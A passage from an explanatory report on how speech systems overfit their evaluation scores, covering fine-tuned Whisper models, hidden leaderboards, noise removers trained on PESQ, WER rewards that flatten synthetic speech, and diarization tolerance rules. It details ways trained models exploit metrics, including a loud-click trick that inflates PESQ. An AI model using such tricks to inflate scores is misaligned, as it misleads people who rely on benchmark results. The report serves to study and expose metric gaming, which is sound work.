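In each of three training runs, Whisper's overall WER rose and MMS's fell. Additional training on a narrow set of recordings therefore doesn't always make a recogniser worse on other speech.

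Gündüz favours the explanation that Whisper's decoder adapts to the wording and style of the training text and then applies them to other speech, much as such decoders may smooth out repetitions. This is still a guess, because the models also differ in size, earlier training and how they represent text, and MMS may simply have had more room to improve. Training Whisper once with the decoder frozen and once with the encoder frozen could test the explanation, but Gündüz didn't do this.

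This experiment is also the best reason to separate the Turkish case from convention matching. KSC2 uses one transcription standard throughout, so Whisper got worse on podcasts and talk shows without any change of convention. Whisper's character errors also rose by 7.63 points, so the loss doesn't come from where transcribers put spaces between words.

Speakers in the Turkish tests read sentences aloud, so the recordings contained few disfluencies. Scoring one of the models with the certification centre's own normaliser changed its WER by about 0.3 points, far less than the winner's deficit. The Turkish results show that fitting a leaderboard's acoustic conditions and kinds of speech can make a model less accurate on other tests. They don't show the same for fitting its transcription convention, so a speech therapist can't infer from them that a leaderboard winner will drop a patient's repetitions.

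### A retrained model draws level

Gündüz then tried to build a model that kept the gains without the loss. Gündüz fine-tuned the larger Whisper large-v3 on 875 hours of more varied speech, with FLEURS removed, and averaged the weights of three versions saved during training. The rule for accepting a model was set in advance.

On 715 FLEURS test sentences, the new model had a WER of 8.16%, compared with 8.26% for unmodified Whisper large-v3. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 points worse to 0.4 points better, so neither model is clearly better. When the same two models were run with different software, the new model's WER was 0.21 points higher than Whisper's, which is also within the margin of error. On the held-back YouTube clips, the new model had a WER of 17.01%, compared with 20.28% for unmodified Whisper.

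So a developer can apparently gain accuracy on familiar speech without losing any on FLEURS. It isn't clear which change made the difference, because the starting model, the training data and the selection method all changed at once. Gündüz had also used other FLEURS sentences to decide when to stop training, which would tend to favour the new model on this test. And the maintainer hasn't scored it on the noisy hidden recordings that raised concern, so nobody knows whether it would beat unmodified Whisper on them.

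Gündüz has since put the 20-condition test online as a public leaderboard with 18 systems. The systems rank in almost the same order on MediaSpeech as on the noisy, compressed recordings, with a correlation of 0.94. The order changes more at the top, where the MediaSpeech leader falls to fifth and unmodified Whisper large-v3 rises to second. Of the four adapted models whose starting point is documented, all but Gündüz's retrained model do worse on the noisy, compressed recordings than the model they started from.

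### Hidden references follow a convention too

Keeping the recordings secret protects individual answers, but a developer can still learn the general style of the references from test scores. Suppose a hidden set has 4 spoken repetitions for every 100 reference words, and its references keep 90% of them. A recogniser that writes every repetition makes 0.4 errors on repetitions per 100 words, and one that omits them all makes 3.6. A developer who submitted both versions would see a gap of 3.2 points and know which style to use.

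Hugging Face lists which of the Open ASR Leaderboard's private splits keep disfluencies, so developers don't have to work this out themselves. If the private average became the main ranking, they would have a reason to make their systems transcribe repetitions in conversational speech.

Artificial Analysis wants verbatim transcripts for its hidden clips, as it does for its public ones. The participants edited the prompts to match what they had said, and staff then checked every transcript. A recogniser that corrects a reader's slip therefore loses points.

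Hiding a test set also makes mistakes in its reference transcripts harder to find. Outsiders discovered the missing courtesies and wrong numbers in VoxPopuli because they could listen to the recordings. Users of a hidden set depend on the owner's checks. Hugging Face says it built tools to find transcripts that don't match the audio in its private sets, but only the maintainers and suppliers can judge how well the tools worked.

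A hidden benchmark can still accept more than one transcription of the same speech. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues built Voice of India, a closed benchmark, from 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations in 15 languages. Its references accept variant spellings, and the Hindi part of Monsoon also accepts them. For disfluencies, the owners of a hidden set could publish a separate score for each convention, as Choi and colleagues recommend. A developer who changed a model's style to improve one score would then usually make another worse.

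## The same problem in speech enhancement, synthesis and speaker labelling

Developers of other speech technologies also rank their systems by automatic scores, and some train directly on those scores. Speech enhancement removes noise from recordings, speech synthesis turns text into speech, and speaker labelling identifies who spoke when. In enhancement and synthesis, researchers can check a good score by asking people to listen to the output, so the evidence that optimising a score can do harm is more direct than it is for transcription.

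### A noise remover trained on PESQ

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a program that estimates how listeners would rate a processed recording on a scale from 1 to 5. It needs a clean version of the same speech for comparison. It matches the two in loudness and timing, converts both into a form modelled on human hearing, adds up the differences, and turns the total into a predicted rating. The International Telecommunication Union adopted PESQ as a standard for telephone systems in 2001 and replaced it with a successor, POLQA, in 2011. Speech enhancement researchers still use PESQ more than any other quality score.

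De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained one neural network design towards different goals to show what can happen when developers train on the score they report. One version learned to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean recording. Another, the "PESQetarian", learned to maximise a close approximation of PESQ. The table gives average results on a standard set of 824 noisy recordings. The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the energy of the wanted speech with the energy of everything else, and WER measures how accurately a recogniser transcribes the audio.

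| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared difference | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. But ten audio experts who rated a sample of the recordings liked its output least, below even the unprocessed noisy speech. The model had added high-pitched artefacts. Testing the output with a speech recogniser would not have revealed the problem, since the WER was almost the same as for the noisy original.

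The researchers trained another version to raise PESQ while making the distortion as large as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The researchers then tested the click alone by replacing only the first audio sample of each noisy file with the number 666. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have been the fourth-best result on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

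The trick works because PESQ adjusts loudness using the total energy of the recording, and one huge value distorts that total. PESQ then underestimates how much the noisy speech differs from the clean speech. A later step multiplies the first sample by zero, which removes the click itself from the comparison. De Oliveira and colleagues found that a more robust loudness estimate blocks the trick and hardly changes the scores of ordinary recordings. It wouldn't have stopped the PESQetarian, which used other weaknesses.

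A speech enhancement model can keep raising its PESQ score with audio that nobody would want, whereas a recogniser that matches a transcription convention at least produces a legitimate transcript.

### PESQ as one goal among several

Developers usually combine PESQ with other training goals, which should rule out the worst tricks. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested this approach with two existing noise removers. They compared three versions of one, which two of the researchers had helped to design, giving PESQ no weight, a medium weight or a high weight in training. In the table, "familiar" recordings come from the same collection as the training data, and "new" ones come from a different collection.

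| Weight of PESQ in training | PESQ, familiar | PESQ, new | Signal-to-distortion ratio, new | Strength in listening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 12.67 dB | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 7.90 dB | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 3.23 dB | 0.095 |

Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of recordings and picked the better one in each pair. The last column summarises their choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which a version of strength $a$ beats one of strength $b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. The version trained without PESQ would beat the high-weight version about 85% of the time and the medium-weight version about 59% of the time. The order of the three versions by PESQ score is the reverse of the experts' order.

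On familiar recordings, listeners liked the version with the medium weight about as much as the one trained without PESQ. On new recordings, they more clearly preferred the version without PESQ. For the other noise remover, training on PESQ raised the PESQ score from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar recordings but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on new ones. That model had learned from a neural network that approximates PESQ, and the approximation was less accurate on unfamiliar speech.

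Reporting several scores may not reveal the problem. Many papers add three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which combine PESQ with other measurements. In this study PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variation, so a model that exploits PESQ will usually score well on them too. *Navigating PESQ* (2025) compared PESQ with listeners' ratings from several tests and found much weaker agreement in a test that included a system optimised on PESQ.

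### Scores that need no clean recording

Newer programs predict listeners' ratings from the processed recording alone. Developers increasingly use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, and some are much easier to exploit than others. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained a model to make small changes to speech that would raise its predicted rating. They counted an attempt as a success if the rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The attempts succeeded on 90% of recordings against a predictor called NISQA and on 6% against one called UTMOS.

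They then used a third predictor to train a small noise remover. Its predicted rating rose by 0.26 points while PESQ fell by 0.23 and the signal-to-distortion ratio by 6.1 dB. Retraining the predictor on examples of successful attacks nearly removed the loss in PESQ, but the signal-to-distortion ratio still fell by 5.8 dB. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so it isn't clear how much worse the output sounded.

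There are also signs of the problem in the Real-TSE Challenge, where teams had to extract one person's voice from a mixture. *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026) notes that clean studio speech scores only about 3.2 on the predictor DNSMOS, yet some scores on the leaderboard were higher. It suggests that some teams may have unintentionally trained their systems to exploit the predictor. That is plausible, but the report doesn't show how any other team trained its system.

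### Why a recogniser grades synthetic speech

A synthesiser can skip, repeat or mispronounce words. Listening to thousands of samples takes too long, so developers run a recogniser on the generated audio and compare its transcript with the text they gave the synthesiser. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), which describes this procedure for Pashto, also runs the recogniser on natural speech, because the recogniser will make some of the errors itself.

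The text given to a synthesiser is known exactly, so the reference has no errors, but the way the recogniser transcribes speech still affects the score. Suppose the text is "I, I want two tickets", and the synthesiser says every word. A recogniser that drops repetitions writes "I want two tickets", for a WER of 20%. A synthesiser that wrongly skipped the second "I" would get the same score. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes training a synthesiser on deliberately repetitive text with a reward based on WER and similarity to the target voice. That reward can teach the synthesiser to say repeated words only if the recogniser transcribes them.

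Changing the scoring setup can also move a synthesiser's score by as much as a real improvement. The developers of CosyVoice 2 reported a WER of 2.57% on a common English test, but another team's setup gave 3.09%, according to *TigerTTS* (2026). That 0.52-point difference is more than half of the 0.90-point gap between the developers' figure and TigerTTS's own score of 1.67%.

Speech recognisers now make fewer errors on the best synthetic speech than on human recordings. In *EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026), human recordings had a WER of 1.86% and the synthesiser FishAudio-S2 had 0.99%, yet listeners found the synthesiser slightly less human-like. A WER below the human level may mean that a voice is unusually easy to transcribe, which isn't the same as sounding natural. *TTSDS2* (2025) likewise concludes that WER can't consistently predict listeners' ratings. The strongest correlation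 it found was −0.45, for recordings of children's speech.

### Accurate words in a monotone

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean synthesiser to be easy to transcribe. Prosody is the melody and rhythm of speech. They started from a model that had learned from 36,000 hours of Korean and then from 18 hours of one woman's conversations with customers. They then used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each version of a sentence that the model produced:

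$$R=\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.6}{U_c}+\dfrac{0.4}{U_\ell}},\qquad U_c=1-\tanh(\tau_c\,c),\qquad U_\ell=e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}$$

Here $c$ is the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of words, and $\ell$ is low when the recogniser assigns the intended text a high probability. The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly the reward falls as $c$ and $\ell$ rise. A poor result on either one lowers the whole reward. The formula has no term for pitch, so lively and flat versions of the same text get the same reward if the recogniser transcribes them equally well.

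The researchers tested the models on 50 call-centre sentences. They asked 27 people which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow. They then converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess and are higher for models that win more often.

| Model | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Rewarded for transcription accuracy | 2.20% | 754 |
| Also rewarded for similarity to the target voice | 42.63% | 879 |
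| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The model trained with a reward for accuracy had the lowest character error rate of all the systems tested, including three commercial ones, but also the lowest Elo rating. Its pitch varied less than the starting model's, and listeners heard a near-monotone. It rated 396 points below the starting model, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would choose the starting model about nine times in ten. Flat speech is probably more regular and so easier to transcribe, although the researchers didn't test why the pitch became flatter.

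Adding a reward for similarity to the target voice made training unstable. The model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, which raised its character error rate to 42.63%.

The remedy was direct preference optimisation. People heard two versions of a sentence and picked the more natural one, and training made the model more likely to produce the chosen version and less likely to produce the other. Each round used only 200 choices. After two rounds the model had the highest Elo rating, and its CER was 0.7 points higher than the starting model's.

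This is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the harm, because the preference-trained model started from the same model and kept its intonation. It's weaker evidence that preferences improve a synthesiser. Shin and colleagues write that the method "restores" prosody, but they applied it to the starting model, not the monotone one, so it avoided the collapse without reversing it. Rounds 1 and 3 ended below the starting model. Round 2 ended 40 points above it, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons, but with so few votes that lead could easily be chance.

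### Tests and remedies from 2026

The closest 2026 test of the same effect is in *HPRO*, which trains a synthesiser to express emotion. Without the rewards for emotion, the model had the lowest WER, 3.80%, but its speech had little expression. Without the rewards for content, WER rose to 13.61%. The full set of rewards gave the most expressive speech, with a WER of 4.02%. This fits Shin and colleagues' result, but the model trained without emotion rewards may only have failed to become expressive, whereas the Korean model lost intonation it already had.

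A WER reward doesn't always visibly reduce speech quality. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one to train a program that compresses speech for very slow connections. WER fell from 4.64% to about 3.5%, while PESQ and three other automatic measures hardly changed, though none of these four measures intonation directly. A compression program also starts from a real recording with its own intonation, so it may be less able to flatten it than a synthesiser.

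Many developers now combine WER with other rewards. Li and colleagues gave WER three times the weight of a reward for stressing the right word. WER fell from 4.82% to 3.30%, and the score for correct emphasis rose from 0.67 to 0.75. Their training changed only how long each utterance lasted, so a collapse in pitch was unlikely. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, by Alibaba's Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), uses separate rewards for content, length, variety and the timing of pauses. The resulting model ranked first in Artificial Analysis's blind listening comparison in July 2026, although its lead over the next system was within the margin of error.

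*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compares training a speech synthesiser on single rewards with training it on a combination. Training on the quality predictor SCOREQ alone raised that score almost to its maximum, but the audio degenerated into padding and its Elo rating among listeners fell from 2098 to 1675. An equal mix of WER and two other predictors prevented this decline but produced no clear improvement. Its rating was 2125, within the margin of error of the starting model's. WER may not be what prevented the decline, because one of the two predictors did just as well alone.

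Combining rewards can also fail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, rewarded a Cantonese synthesiser for correct pronunciation and for sounding like health workers speaking to older adults. The model exaggerated the health workers' slow delivery. Its recordings averaged 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 5.4 in theirs, and the rating from eight older listeners fell from 3.55 to 2.70 out of 5. When the researchers kept retraining the reward model on the synthesiser's latest output, the rating rose to 3.78.

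### A quarter of a second around each change of speaker

Speaker labelling, or diarization, has a problem more like that of transcription, because its scores depend on rules about what to count. The usual measure is the diarization error rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\text{missed speech}+\text{false speech}+\text{speech given to the wrong person}}{\text{total speech}}$$

The error rate for speaker labelling is calculated from four lengths of time. In an example from *From Modular to End-to-End Speaker Diarization* (2024), a system misses 1 second of speech, marks 1 second of silence as speech and assigns 2.5 seconds to the wrong person. These errors total 4.5 seconds out of 11 seconds of speech, so the error rate is 40.9%.

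People who mark the reference by hand disagree about exactly when a speaker starts and stops. NIST therefore allowed scorers to ignore a quarter of a second on each side of every boundary. *A Review of Speaker Diarization* (2021) calls this the most widely used scheme. Many older evaluations also left out any stretch where two people spoke at once.

The tolerance removes whole words from scoring as well as disputes over timing. If someone says "right" in 0.4 seconds, the margins around its start and end cover the whole word, so a system that misses it is not penalised. In a minute of quick conversation with 20 immediate changes of speaker, 10 seconds go unscored. Leaving out overlapping speech also removes interruptions and many of the short replies that listeners make while another person is talking.

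Different benchmarks use different rules:

| Evaluation | Tolerance at each boundary | Overlapping speech |
|---|---|---|
| *Fearless Steps Challenge Phase-1 Evaluation Plan* (2022) | 0.25 seconds | Not scored |
| VoxCeleb challenge, in *EML System Description for VoxCeleb Speaker Diarization Challenge 2020* (2020) | 0.25 seconds | Scored |
| *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) | None | Scored |

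The Fearless Steps rules also treat two stretches of speech by the same person as one if the pause between them is a second or less. A system that correctly marks such a pause as silence gets an error for missed speech.

*DIVE* (Zeghidour, Teboul and Grangier, 2021) shows how much the treatment of overlapping speech can matter. With the quarter-second tolerance, the DIVE system had an error rate of 5.9% on a set of telephone conversations when overlap was ignored and 6.7% when it was scored. An earlier system had an error rate of 6.6% with overlap ignored, which is 0.7 points worse than DIVE under the same rule but looks slightly better next to DIVE's 6.7%. The earlier system had also received the correct locations of speech and silence in advance.

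### Training to the tolerance

Zeghidour and colleagues also built the scoring rule into their training. A model normally learns from its mistakes at every moment of a recording. They made theirs ignore mistakes within the tolerance around each boundary, explicitly to match the evaluation. They then compared it with the same model trained normally.

With the modified training, the error rate under the tolerant rule fell faster and reached a lower value. Under the strict rule, which counts every mistake, the modified model stopped improving early, while the normally trained model kept improving. This is direct evidence of a developmental effect, because fitting one scoring convention improved the result under that convention and limited improvement under another. The evidence comes from one model and one set of conversations, and Zeghidour and colleagues plot the results as curves without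 listing the final figures.

They had a good reason for the change, since unreliable labels near the boundaries can mislead a model. The strict score isn't necessarily more accurate. If annotators tend to start segments slightly early, a model can lower its strict error rate by learning to do the same, which would be a form of convention matching.

### What listening can settle

A listening test is enough to show that PESQ was a poor training target for the PESQetarian, because nobody needs a noise remover that makes recordings sound worse. Listening is also enough to show that training has gone wrong when a call-centre voice turns monotone.

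Listening tests also have limits, especially for good systems. Asonitis and colleagues examined comparisons between four commercial synthesisers, in which 15 people judged each pair. When they randomly split the 15 into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. For older systems with audible faults, they agreed on 81%. Results also depend on who the listeners are and what they are asked. Shin and colleagues asked only about pitch and flow, which may be why their listeners rated the model with a CER of 42.63% above the most accurate one.

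Whether a repeated "I" belongs in a transcript depends on who will use it, so more listeners wouldn't resolve the main disagreement in transcription. They could only confirm that the speaker said the word twice. The precision needed in speaker labels can also depend on the user. A quarter of a second makes no difference to someone who wants names beside the paragraphs of meeting minutes, but it can hide an entire interruption from a researcher who studies them.
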